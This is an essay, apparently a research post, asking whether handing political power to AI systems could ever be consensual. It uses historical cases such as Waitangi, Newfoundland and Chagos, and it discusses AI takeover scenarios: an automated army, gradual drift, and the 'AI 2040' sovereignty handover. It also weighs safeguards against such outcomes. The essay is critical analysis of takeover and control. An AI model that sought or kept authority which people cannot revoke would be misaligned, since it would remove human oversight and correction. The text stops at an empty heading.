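A company that sells AI services to a government below cost may be trying to win customers, or it may want the government to become unable to stop using the services. The contract would look the same either way, and outsiders might learn the company's motive only from its private letters.

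### A treaty with two meanings

In February 1840 Māori chiefs began signing the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown. Officials sent nine copies around New Zealand, only one of them in English, according to 1News' *Te Tiriti* (2024). More than 500 chiefs signed the Māori text. Te Papa's *The content of the Treaty of Waitangi* reports that 39 signed the English text.

In the English text of the Treaty of Waitangi, Māori chiefs ceded "sovereignty" to Queen Victoria. In the Māori text they gave her *kāwanatanga*, the right of governance, as the Waitangi Tribunal's *Signing of te Tiriti* explains, and kept their *rangatiratanga*, or chiefly authority. Many Māori knew these words from the missionaries' translation of the Bible, which called Pontius Pilate a *kāwana*, or governor, and used *rangatiratanga* for the kingdom of God. A chief could therefore reasonably have thought that he was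 accepting a governor but would still rule his own people.

Henry Williams, the missionary who translated the Treaty of Waitangi, may have chosen words that the chiefs would accept, according to NZHistory, which adds that he believed British rule would be good for Māori. NZHistory also suggests that his spoken explanations to the chiefs may have mattered more than either text. The spoken explanations would not have helped the chiefs much, because they emphasised the benefits and played down how complete the transfer of power would be, according to Archives New Zealand's *Ngā kōrero i te Tiriti o Waitangi reo Pākehā, reo Māori hoki*.

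In 2014 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the Crown, found that Māori had not ceded sovereignty in the 1840 treaty with Britain. Morrison and Huygens report in *The significance of the Treaty of Waitangi* that the courts and the Tribunal nevertheless accept the Crown's right to govern as long as it protects Māori interests, a position many Māori reject. Some historians think the treaty's English and Māori texts are closer in meaning than they appear, because British officials at the time could speak of sovereignty and still expect the chiefs to run their own people's affairs.

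The ballot paper in the imagined referendum could have the same defect. Suppose it asked whether an AI system should "administer" the courts, while the law behind it gave the system the final say on every judgment. Many voters would think they were approving a clerical role. American courts have long interpreted treaties with Native American nations as the Native signatories would have understood them. If the same rule applied to the referendum, the system would get only the clerical role.

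### A vote after the army had arrived

The Austrian chancellor, Kurt Schuschnigg, called a vote for 13 March 1938 on whether his country should stay independent. German troops marched in on 12 March, and Germany annexed Austria the next day. The Nazis then held their own vote on 10 April, in which 99.73% officially approved the annexation.

The Nazis excluded between 300,000 and 400,000 Austrians, mainly Jews and determined opponents, from the 1938 plebiscite on Germany's annexation of Austria, according to *The Plebiscite* by DÖW, an Austrian archive on the Nazi period. The ballot had a large circle for yes and a smaller one for no, according to German History in Documents and Images. It asked voters in a single question whether they agreed with the annexation and whether they voted for Hitler's party, so nobody could accept one and refuse the other. The annexation was also already an established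 fact, as the Leo Baeck Institute points out, so Austrians who voted no could hardly expect German troops to leave.

Some of the Austrian support for joining Germany in 1938 was real. Catholic bishops called for a yes vote, and DÖW's historians think the propaganda worked on many Austrians. Schuschnigg's planned vote on independence wouldn't have been fair either, since he had barred everyone under 24 and printed only yes slips. So nobody knows how many Austrians wanted to join Germany. The official yes vote of 99.73% isn't evidence of how many did, because the Nazis would have announced a similar figure whatever people thought. A 60% yes vote in a free election would have been much better evidence.

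A referendum on an AI system that already runs the police and pays pensions would also come too late, even if every adult could vote and the count was honest.

### A legislature that voted itself out of existence

Newfoundland, now part of Canada, was a self-governing dominion of about 280,000 people when it nearly went bankrupt in the Depression. It surrendered self-government lawfully, and no army was involved.

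Newfoundland and Labrador House of Assembly's *The Debates of the Newfoundland Legislature 1933* (2010) describes how Newfoundland gave up self-government. In December 1932 Britain and Canada agreed to lend Newfoundland the money for its next interest payment if it accepted a royal commission. The commissioners were a British peer and two Canadian bankers, one of whom was already advising Newfoundland's government. On 21 November 1933 they recommended that officials appointed by Britain should run the country until it could support itself and its people asked for self-government back. The legislature met on 27 November, agreed, and closed on 2 December. A referendum had been discussed, but the government didn't hold one. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, it also rejected the opposition's proposal to wait a week.

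Newfoundland's prime minister, Frederick Alderdice, told the legislature that people were half starving and asked, "would we not give up almost anything?" In London, the minister in charge, J. H. Thomas, said that Newfoundland was giving up its status voluntarily. In the debate on the UK Parliament's *Newfoundland Bill*, he called the petition from Newfoundland's leaders the best evidence that the people wanted this. James Maxton, a socialist MP, answered that the bill did nothing for distressed Newfoundlanders and a great deal for Newfoundland's bondholders.

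Thomas may have been right about public opinion. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Impacts of the Collapse of Responsible Government* explains that there was little protest at first, partly because many people thought party politics was corrupt. But a petition from politicians is poor evidence of what voters want, and there was time to ask the voters.

The commission's choice among the alternatives was also open to question. It had considered and rejected default, selling Labrador and joining Canada. Default would have hurt Newfoundland, but also its creditors and, as Thomas said, the credit of the other dominions. So two of the governments that appointed the commission had their own reasons for ruling out default.

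British rule of Newfoundland through the Commission of Government lasted fifteen years. Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *The Commission of Government, 1934-1949* describes how military spending during the Second World War made Newfoundland rich enough to lend money to Britain. People still had to wait until 1948 for a vote on how they would be governed. An elected convention voted to leave union with Canada off the ballot paper, but Britain put it on. In June 1948, 44.6% chose a return to self-government, 41.1% union with Canada, and 14.3% continued rule by the commission. Union with Canada won the second round in July with 52.3%.

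Newfoundlanders therefore got elections back, though as citizens of a Canadian province. They had no way to force a return to elections earlier. Thomas had admitted in 1933 that final authority over the new government would lie with a minister in London.

### Treaties obtained by fraud, threats or economic pressure

Before the First World War, a treaty was usually valid even if one state had forced it on another. *The Nullity of Treaties Imposed by Unlawful Coercion, in Historical Perspective* (Yáñez-Barnuevo, 2022) traces how this changed after states renounced war in 1928 and the UN Charter banned the threat or use of force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) put the new rule in writing. It covers only later treaties between states, but its grounds for invalidity can be compared with older cases. The table follows the numbering in the official British text published by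 the foreign ministry (FCDO, 1980).

| Article | Ground | Effect | A case that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Fraud by another negotiating state | The deceived state may challenge its consent | Waitangi, if Williams meant to mislead |
| 50 | Corruption of a state's representative | The state may challenge its consent | The payments to the Choctaw chiefs, if they were bribes |
| 51 | Threats against the representative | The consent has no legal effect | Hitler bullying the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, into signing away his country in 1939 |
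| 52 | Threat or use of force against the state, contrary to the UN Charter | The treaty is void | Austria, although Germany annexed it by statute rather than by treaty |

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that discovers a fraud but carries on with the treaty can lose its right to object, much as the victim of a threat can affirm a contract. This rule doesn't cover coercion, so a treaty that an invader forced on a state remains invalid however long the state stays silent.

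The table does not include economic pressure. At the conference that drafted the Convention, nineteen states, mostly from Africa, Asia and Latin America, wanted Article 52 to cover economic and political pressure as well as force. Western delegates objected that the idea was too vague and would let states escape treaties they later regretted. Poor countries nearly always negotiate with rich ones under some economic pressure, and a loan treaty is hard to imagine without it.

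The nineteen states dropped their proposal in return for a separate declaration, which the United Nations (1969) circulated to its members. In it, the conference condemned the use of military, political or economic pressure to coerce a state into a treaty. But the declaration is part of the conference's Final Act, not the Convention, so it doesn't make any treaty void. The United Nations' *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) also recalls a duty to refrain from economic coercion, but doesn't provide that such coercion invalidates a treaty.

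These rules would therefore not have invalidated Newfoundland's surrender, even if it had been a treaty between two independent states. They also would not invalidate a treaty that gave an AI system power over a country because the country's neighbours had threatened to stop trading with it.

### How a people may join another state

The UN General Assembly's *Principles which should guide Members* (resolution 1541, 1960) set a higher standard for colonies. The Assembly passed it by 69 votes to 2, with 21 abstentions. A colony could achieve self-government by becoming independent, entering *free association* with an independent state, or integrating with one.

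According to the text on Refworld, free association requires a voluntary choice through "informed and democratic processes", and the people remain free to change their status later. Integration can be permanent, but the people must get the same rights as everyone else in the state they join. They must also know how their status will change, and the vote must be impartial and open to all adults.

A people may permanently give up its separate government if it gets an equal share in the government that replaces it. Newfoundlanders elected seven members of the Canadian House of Commons in 1949. East Germany's freely elected parliament voted by 294 to 62 in August 1990 to join West Germany, and East Germans voted in a national election that December. Their economy was collapsing and the process took only months, which suggests that haste and hardship don't always invalidate consent.

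A handover is as permanent as integration, but it gives nobody a vote over the new government. If the same standard applied, people could let an AI system govern only under free association, which would preserve their right to change their minds, so they could not agree to a permanent handover.

### Consent from a body under the other side's authority

In 1965 Britain wanted to separate the Chagos Islands from Mauritius, then a British colony, so that the United States could build a military base on the island of Diego Garcia. The International Court of Justice's *Separation of the Chagos* (2019) draws on British government files, which show that officials believed Britain could take the islands without anyone's consent, but that criticism at the United Nations would lose most of its force if Mauritian ministers agreed first.

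The Mauritian premier, Seewoosagur Ramgoolam, offered a 99-year lease and suggested that Mauritius become independent first and negotiate afterwards, but he got neither. On 22 September a private secretary wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Wilson, that the aim of the next day's meeting with Ramgoolam was to "frighten him with hope" of independence. Wilson told Ramgoolam that he might go home with independence or without it, and that Britain could take Diego Garcia with his agreement or by order. Later that day Ramgoolam accepted the separation of the islands in principle, in return for up to £3 million and a promise that Britain would give them back when it no longer needed them. The next day, Britain announced that it favoured independence.

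The judges advised, by 13 votes to 1, that Britain had not lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. In their view, Britain could not make an international agreement with a body under its own authority. The British governor appointed the Mauritian ministers, and Britain held nearly all the real power. The judges held that consent given in such a situation needs "heightened scrutiny" and that the ministers' consent had not expressed the free and genuine will of the people.

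The opinion wasn't binding, but in May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand over the islands and keep the base on Diego Garcia for 99 years, close to what Ramgoolam had offered sixty years earlier.

The islanders had even less say. Britain removed them between 1967 and 1973. When it later paid about £4 million in compensation, 1,344 of them could collect their share only by putting their signature or thumbprint on a form that gave up their right to return. The form was a page of legal English with no Creole translation, and only 12 people refused.

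### How far the comparison with AI holds

The Chagos case applies most directly to AI. By the time a parliament votes on a handover, its members may rely on the AI system for their briefings and on its maker for jobs in their constituencies. They would be free to vote no only in the way that Ramgoolam was free to go home without independence. He suggested independence first and negotiation afterwards, and the same order would be a good test of the members' consent. If they would refuse the handover once they could manage without the system, they are agreeing mainly because they need it.

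Newfoundland's experience suggests that it also matters who drew up the list of alternatives. If the company selling the system employs the experts who reject every other plan, voters have only the company's word that they have no choice.

International law applies less well to AI handovers. Diplomats wrote its rules to protect peoples and states from other states, and an AI system is not a state. No rule on the right to self-determination clearly forbids a people from giving its government to a machine, and an advocate could even call a free vote for a handover an exercise of that right.

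In all these cases, power went to other people, who had to face critics. British officials worried about the United Nations, and MPs attacked the Newfoundland bill in the House of Commons. New Zealand's parliament set up the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear complaints against the Crown. An AI system with final authority would face opposition only if it allowed it.

Human rulers wanted land, military bases and repayment of debts, while an AI system might want none of these. Still, human rule did not protect the Choctaw. The United States drove most of them west of the Mississippi in the 1830s.

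People could also undo some of these surrenders, but usually with help from others who had kept their power. Allied armies ended the annexation of Austria in 1945, and the British government gave Newfoundlanders a vote on how they would be governed. If a single country handed over power to an AI system, other countries might still be able to help its people, though perhaps only by fighting an automated army. If every country had handed over power, none would be able to help.

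## Where peaceful succession ends and forced displacement begins

In January 1893, Queen Liliʻuokalani of Hawaii gave up her throne. A group of businessmen and lawyers, mostly of American or European descent, had declared the monarchy abolished, and 162 armed sailors and marines from an American warship had landed in Honolulu. One policeman was shot and wounded, but nobody died. The queen wrote that she yielded under protest to "the superior force of the United States of America".

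The transfer was peaceful, but hardly anyone would call it consensual. Violence can also be consensual, as when two boxers agree to fight.

Gradual disempowerment mostly shows that a transfer of power can be peaceful without being consensual. People rarely need to distinguish the two in a coup, which involves force and lacks consent. In gradual disempowerment, nobody seizes power or agrees to give it up, which can seem to blur the line between peaceful succession and forced displacement. But we can't infer from the absence of force whether anyone agreed.

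### Four questions about a transfer of power

The table asks four questions about five ways in which an AI system could gain power.

| | Did anyone use force? | Would refusers have met force? | Could people refuse at a bearable cost? | Can they reverse the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coup by an automated army | Yes | Yes | No | Only by defeating the army |
| A surrender under threat | No | Yes | No | Only if the threat goes away |
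| A final transfer by vote after heavy persuasion | No | Not for voting no, but for disobeying afterwards | Yes, until the vote | No |
| Drift without any vote | No | Nobody knows until someone tries | Yes at first, then less and less | With growing difficulty |
| A reversible delegation | No | Only for breaking the law, as now | Yes | Yes |

Surrender under threat is as much a forced displacement as a coup. The main difference is that nobody has to die, which matters a great deal. An AI system with an automated army might not have to make a threat if everybody knew what the army could do.

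After the vote, the new government will use force against a citizen who refuses to obey it, but a citizen who refuses to pay an ordinary tax will face force too. Force against individual lawbreakers therefore isn't enough to make a transfer a forced displacement. The more important question is what would have happened if the whole country had refused the transfer.

Drift is the hardest case to classify as peaceful succession or forced displacement. Suppose a woman lets a friend stay for a week. A year later he is still there, has cut his own keys and has replaced most of the furniture. She has never asked him to leave, so neither of them knows whether he would. If she asks and he goes, he was a guest all along, but if he bars the door, he is occupying her house by force, even though he moved in peacefully.

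Drift can become forced displacement decades after people lost control, when they try to take power back and the system stops them. If they are held back only by how much they would lose by going back, they are trapped, but nobody has forced them out, unless somebody increased those losses on purpose.

A displacement is forced if a people would have faced force for refusing, or if somebody deliberately made refusal unbearable. A transfer that meets neither condition may still happen without anyone's agreement.

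### The case that a handover need not wrong anyone

Scott Alexander's essay *Against Against Handover* (October 2026) distinguishes handoverism from successionism. In Parekh's summary, Alexander finds it plausible that people would best serve their own interests by putting aligned AI systems in positions of control.

Parekh arranges five versions of a handover on a slider starting from human control: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. The first name presumably refers to the Turkish army, which saw itself as the guardian of Kemal Atatürk's secular republic. It usually let politicians govern, but it overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980. President Claude suggests an AI head of government, and Parliament of Angels suggests several benevolent systems ruling together. A night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud.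 In the God version, people ask an AI to arrange the world as it sees fit.

Even a Kemalist AI would have final power if it could remove a government and no government could remove it. The versions differ in how often the system would use its power, which matters a lot to people's daily lives but less to whether they could get the power back.

If government exists to serve people's interests, it is a kind of service. A town that automates its waterworks wrongs none of its residents as long as the water stays clean, because few of them cared who opened the valves. An advocate of a handover could say the same about courts and armies, and could argue that if an AI system judged cases more fairly than people do, keeping human judges would send more innocent people to prison.

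The philosopher Joseph Raz developed a theory of this kind, the *service conception* of authority, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). On his account, someone normally has authority over people who would do better by following her directives than by relying on their own judgement. A mountain guide has this kind of authority over a tourist in a blizzard. An AI system with better judgement than everyone about everything would seem to have it over all of us.

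But Raz added the condition that getting the answer right must matter more than deciding for oneself. A dating agency might choose better husbands than women choose for themselves, but that wouldn't entitle it to decide whom they marry. So the service argument works well for water and perhaps for missile launch codes. It works less well for choosing what sort of country to live in, because part of the value of that choice may come from people making it themselves.

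### The handover in *AI 2040*

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario about how governments should manage AI until 2040, gives the most detailed account of a handover. The report offers the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author, summarizes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

In the scenario, the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centres and jointly raise the limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI systems are about as capable as the greatest human geniuses, and put those systems to work on alignment. The two countries don't yet trust these systems, so they keep them in guarded data centres and use AI systems from other companies and countries to monitor everything they do.

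Around 2040, once people are very certain that the systems are fully aligned, they hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government and keep the "policy layer". An American president would still make day-to-day decisions, but an AI system would control the missiles and would refuse to launch them if somebody staged a coup and ordered a nuclear strike for no reason. Alexander's reason for the transfer is that the remaining dangers, such as war and cheating on the agreement, come from people.

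This is a far smaller change than asking a god to arrange the world, and most citizens might hardly notice it. But in Alexander's summary, people keep the policy layer because the aligned systems "continue to let" them. A system that exists to keep weapons away from dangerous people can't return those weapons to everyone who asks. It would have to judge whether a request came from a nation that had changed its mind or from a president planning a coup. In 1922 the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception, that is, when the normal rules no longer apply. By that definition the systems would be sovereign, so Alexander's phrase "continue to let" is accurate.

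Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's decade before superintelligence as a cautious one that keeps "the whole thing reversible". That makes the delegation reversible until about 2040, but afterwards people could reverse it only with the system's permission. According to Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the scenario's writers would prefer a slower handoff, as would he and Richard Ngo, who helped critique the plan.

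### Arguments from reflection and from history

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) wants AI to make most high-stakes decisions once it is aligned, coherent and well tested. He also wants its values to change as it reflects. He has a good reason, since a system that had permanently enforced the moral views of 1750 would have protected slavery. But changing values make consent much harder, because the tests would cover only the values the system has at the handover, while people would be agreeing to obey whatever values it has a century later.

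One reader of Millidge's essay about the decline of the aristocracy defended human disempowerment without claiming that AI would keep serving people. Aristocrats lost relative power, but many gained individually from industry, and some came to care more about other people's welfare than about their class's dominance. The reader argued that people could likewise come to see AI systems as deserving a share of the future, as children do, and that losing power to them peacefully needn't be bad. He conceded that this view was extremely unpopular.

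He is right that nobody is entitled to keep a fixed share of the world's power. But the aristocrats had ruled people who had as good a claim to a say as they did. By 1900 a French count and his gardener each had one vote. After a handover, people wouldn't have an equal say with the AI systems, because no human office could overrule those systems. The comparison with children also depends on whether AI systems have interests that matter morally, which nobody has established.

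### Whether anyone could know that the system is benevolent

Alexander's strongest version applies only after people have satisfied themselves that the AI is fully aligned. Teslo asks how anyone could ever determine that.

A good record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A system with a 5% chance each year of turning against people would still have a 60% chance of going ten years without doing so. A system may also behave well in a guarded data centre for reasons that no longer apply once it controls missiles. Even a 0.1% annual risk of a system turning against people would add up to about 39% over 500 years. People can accept much larger risks with human governments because they can vote those governments out.

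The best outcome Alexander describes is therefore a more mathematical kind of AI that people could prove is aligned, or at least accepts correction. Such a proof would be much better than a long track record. But under the plan, AI systems that people don't fully trust would do most of the research. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, thinks humans working with AI on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers. Soares still calls the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He doubts the plan would work as written, but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades governments to stop altogether.

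A proof would also have to define what the system is aligned with. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, denies that any such thing exists. He describes every person, group and AI as a coalition of conflicting wills. He argues that no settlement lets them all win, so a permanent peace means permanent losers, who would be right to reject their disempowerment. He also wanted his own refusal, "I do not consent," on record.

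An advocate could reply that a good AI doesn't need to settle people's conflicts. It could act like a referee, who lets both teams play and only stops them from injuring each other. That answers part of Zhou's argument, but people couldn't replace a bad AI the way a football league can replace a bad referee.

### Objections that allow for a benevolent system

Teslo's main objection, that people would no longer choose their own direction, applies even if the AI does no harm. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world.

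The AI company employee who expected this outcome told Teslo that it was still much better than what he feared most, that everyone might die. A benevolent ruler is far better than extinction, but the comparison is less convincing when it comes from people who are creating the danger. If a builder digs under a family's house until it is about to collapse and then offers them a flat, they may be wise to take it. But he can't claim that the flat leaves them better off than they ought to be, because they were entitled to a house that stayed up.

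In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to replace humanity are force or trickery. Replacement goes further than a handover, but if a handover is as unpopular as Williams says, anyone who wanted one soon would face a similar obstacle.

Kulveit's claim is too strong if it covers every route to a handover. People can change their minds after an honest debate, and *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he co-wrote, argues that they can also lose power gradually without force or trickery. He allows that some future humanity might choose a handover after reflection, but thinks people should first become much wiser, individually and collectively. He also warns against mistaking progress in persuasion for progress in moral philosophy.

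Republican philosophers object even to an undoubtedly kind ruler, because he is still a master. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Philip Pettit describes a man who gives a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the man begs for the key that evening, the friend interferes with him by refusing but doesn't dominate him, because the man set the terms and can end the arrangement tomorrow. By the same reasoning, an AI system that held a country's missiles and had to return them at a year's notice wouldn't dominate the country.

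A defender could say that the comparison with a master fails for an AI proved to be aligned, because such a system couldn't turn cruel and so has no power to interfere at will. That reply is good as far as the proof goes, but Bentham's Bulldog, who wants the system's values to change, can't use it. And even if the system could never turn cruel, people would have no way to make it do anything it had decided against, however many of them wanted it.

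Supporters of a handover therefore need the system's benevolence to be knowable in advance and lasting. Teslo doubts that anyone could know it, Zhou thinks no system could be benevolent towards everyone at once, and republican theorists think knowing that the system is benevolent wouldn't be enough.

### People who refuse

Suppose a farmer votes no in the imagined referendum, her side loses, and an AI court later orders her off her land. She refuses to recognise the court, so officers or machines carry her out. The handover stayed peaceful only as long as people like her obeyed.

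Democracies also make people obey laws they voted against. In 1983, 66.9% of Irish voters approved a constitutional amendment that in effect banned abortion. The minority had to obey it, but they could go on arguing, and 66.4% of voters chose to repeal it in 2018. The chance of repeal could give many of those who lost in 1983 a reason to accept that the majority was entitled to decide for the time being. The farmer has no such reason to accept the handover, because however many people she persuades, they can't repeal it.

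One remedy would be to let dissenters opt out. A region might keep human judges and teachers while the rest of the country lived under the AI system. This would preserve much of what people care about from day to day. But the region could build a dangerous AI, so the system would probably insist on inspecting its laboratories and controlling its weapons. The region would then run its own schools and courts but remain under the system's ultimate authority.

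Emigration might help dissenters if only some countries handed over power, but *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* also mentions a handoff by humanity as a whole.

Whole countries could be dissenters too. In Scott Alexander's summary of *AI 2040* on Astral Codex Ten, countries other than the United States and China join the agreement as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" in exchange for access to AI and a share of the wealth. Alexander calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people. If the same arrangement governed the handover in 2040, Nigerians and Brazilians would come under a new final authority over nuclear war without a real vote on it. They have no vote on American or Chinese missiles today either, but people can still put pressure on those governments.

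The best reply to the dissenters is that their refusal also affects other people. If human control of nuclear weapons carries a serious risk of war, a minority that blocked a handover would be imposing that risk on everyone who wanted to be rid of it, and nobody is entitled to veto other people's safety. This justifies binding dissenters as far as necessary to prevent harm, much as a city may quarantine a healthy-looking traveller during an epidemic. But like a quarantine, the restrictions should end when the danger does, and someone other than those enforcing them should be able to decide when that is.

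### Whether consent comes in degrees

A patient's consent either permits a surgeon to operate or doesn't, but the conditions that make consent valid come in degrees. For example, a patient can understand most of what the surgeon told her and feel only slightly rushed. Similarly, people taking a driving test drive more or less well, but they either get a licence or don't.

How voluntary consent must be depends on the stakes. Joel Feinberg argued in *Harm to Self* (1986) that a risky choice has to be more voluntary than a safe one before others should accept it, especially if the harm would be irrevocable. A patient who is tired and only half listening can agree to a blood test, but her agreement in that state isn't enough for a surgeon to amputate her leg.

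Partly defective consent can permit something smaller than people apparently agreed to. If a man with mild concussion tells his friend to take his car, the friend may drive him home in it but may not keep it. Similarly, a 70% vote after a one-sided campaign might be enough to let an AI system draft the budget for two years while parliament keeps the power to reject it. It wouldn't be enough to permanently transfer control over the courts and the army.

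Whether a handover is peaceful succession or forced displacement depends on what is wrong with the consent. If voters were badly informed, they may still have agreed to the part they understood. If the company behind the system threatened them, it can't claim any benefit from the vote, however small, even if the voters were only moderately frightened.

With drift, there is no vote to interpret. People have at most put up with the arrangement, like the woman whose friend stayed for a year. Their tolerance may permit it to continue, but only until they ask for their power back.

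## Safeguards that would make agreement more credible

Voters would need more protection before a handover than a house buyer in England has before a purchase, because they could never sell up and move afterwards. The buyer usually hires a surveyor to look for damp and a solicitor to explain the lease. She can also pull out until the two sides exchange contracts, which gives her initial enthusiasm time to fade.

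### Independent information and advice

Voters can hardly judge an AI system if everything they know about it comes from its maker. Parliament could pay for inspectors with a right to see the system's failures. Citizens could also advise one another, as they have in Oregon, which began convening panels of about two dozen randomly chosen voters in 2010. Each panel studied a ballot measure for several days and wrote a page about it for the official voters' pamphlet.

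Some *citizens' assemblies*, in which randomly selected people hear evidence and make recommendations, have already discussed AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland, where 40 people agreed on 20 proposals in November 2025. The proposals centred on privacy, transparency and "meaningful human control", according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* describes another in Snohomish County, Washington State, where 29 residents spent about 40 hours on recommendations for the county's use of AI.

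The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports an online exercise with 503 people from the United States and India. After briefings and sessions with experts, participants were wary of letting AI agents handle medical or financial matters, but were more open to it with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. Consent given on that condition ends if somebody later removes the approval step.

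These groups discussed how to use and regulate AI, not whether to give it final authority. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are good at deciding how much risk a society should bear, but poorly suited to diagnosing technical faults. An assembly could therefore decide how sure people must be that a system is aligned, but specialists would have to work out how much certainty is possible.

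Advisers may not stay independent. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, collaborated on the Stanford exercise, although academics and nonprofits checked the briefings. Many voters would also want an AI adviser. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, 49.7% said that, for community decisions, they would most like an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided. The political theorist Hélène Landemore warns in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that AI systems are not neutral, citing a comparison by *The Economist* in which leading models often showed more extreme values than the average person in 88 countries.

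The law can also forbid some kinds of persuasion. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if these seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to choose something they otherwise would not have. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

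However, the ban covers only techniques that cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A company that lied to voters about its system's failures could argue that they got good government and so weren't harmed. The ban probably also doesn't cover a chatbot that persuades people with many true but one-sided claims.

### A description of the whole path

To keep small delegations from adding up unnoticed, a government could publish the full sequence of planned delegations before making the first one. Delegating any power not listed in the document would require a new vote. Officials could still avoid that vote by listing "further functions as appropriate", which would cover everything.

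On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on capability limits that can loosen over time. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each threshold. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman say that AI should keep people in control, and that this is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they also argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

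They suggest measuring progress by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Faisal notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that the score is hard to compare across companies and doesn't capture what models gain by reasoning step by step. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because the company calculates them on its own private code.

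Altman and Brockman's plan to limit how much smarter than people AI can get leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the plan a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since the plan offers a test for the first threshold based on whether developers can still monitor what their models do. But the limits may rise as human abilities grow. If those abilities include what people can do with AI's help, each better model would raise its own limit.

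### Supermajorities and repeated votes

A large majority is harder to manufacture than a narrow one. If a handover needs two-thirds of the vote, deception has to move about 17 voters in every hundred to turn a losing minority into a winning side. Even a shift that large is possible, since a single open conversation with a chatbot moved answers by 21 percentage points in one experiment. The threshold can also take turnout into account. In 1979, 51.6% of voters in a Scottish referendum supported a devolved assembly, but Scotland didn't get one because the law required yes votes from 40% of the electorate and only 32.9% had voted yes.

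Requiring repeated votes gives the effects of persuasion time to fade. Sweden's parliament can change the constitution only by passing the same text twice, with a general election in between. But the rule must require consecutive yes votes, or a government can keep asking until it wins. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Treaty of Nice in 2001, and 16 months later the government asked again and won. Suppose a handover has a 30% chance of passing each vote, because of a good campaign or brief anger at ministers, and the votes are independent. A government that may ask five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one yes (1 − 0.7⁵). If it needs two in a row and may try only once, its chance is 9%. Repetition does little, though, against a company that can afford to run its campaign again before every vote.

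The signatories of the best-known demand for broad agreement, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". They don't specify how strong the buy-in must be or which public must give it. They also ask only for agreement to build superintelligence, which people could give without agreeing to be governed by it.

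*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes how such a ban could work. States would prohibit training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit some models had already passed in 2025. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Inspectors would monitor the chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 high-end chips outside a monitored site. The council governing the agreement would initially consist of the United States and China, so public support in Brazil might have little influence.

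### Powers that expire

When delegated power expires automatically, people who want to extend it have to win the argument again. For example, British commanders lose their legal power to discipline soldiers unless Parliament renews the Armed Forces Act every year.

An expiry date only works if the body that renews the power is free to refuse. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament, was due to lapse in 1937. By then every member of the Reichstag owed his seat to the Nazis, and the Reichstag renewed the act. A parliament that relies on an AI system for its briefings would be freer to refuse than the Reichstag was, but it might renew the system's powers just as reliably.

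An expiry date is also incompatible with a complete handover. If power returns to people after ten years, the transfer was never final, and if the system can decide to keep that power, the date does not bind it.

### People who can still do the work

If an AI system's authority to draft the budget lapses, people must be able to draft it themselves. A finance ministry could keep a small staff who write one budget in every four without the system. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed lessons in navigating by the stars, years after dropping them, because an enemy might disable GPS.

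Such drills cost money every year and seem pointless until people need them, so ministers will be tempted to cut them. They can also test only whether people can do the work, and not whether they can notice faults. People seem to lose the ability to notice faults first, so the system's reports should sometimes contain planted errors. Airports test their staff this way by adding fake weapons to luggage scanner images.

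### An income that survives a no vote

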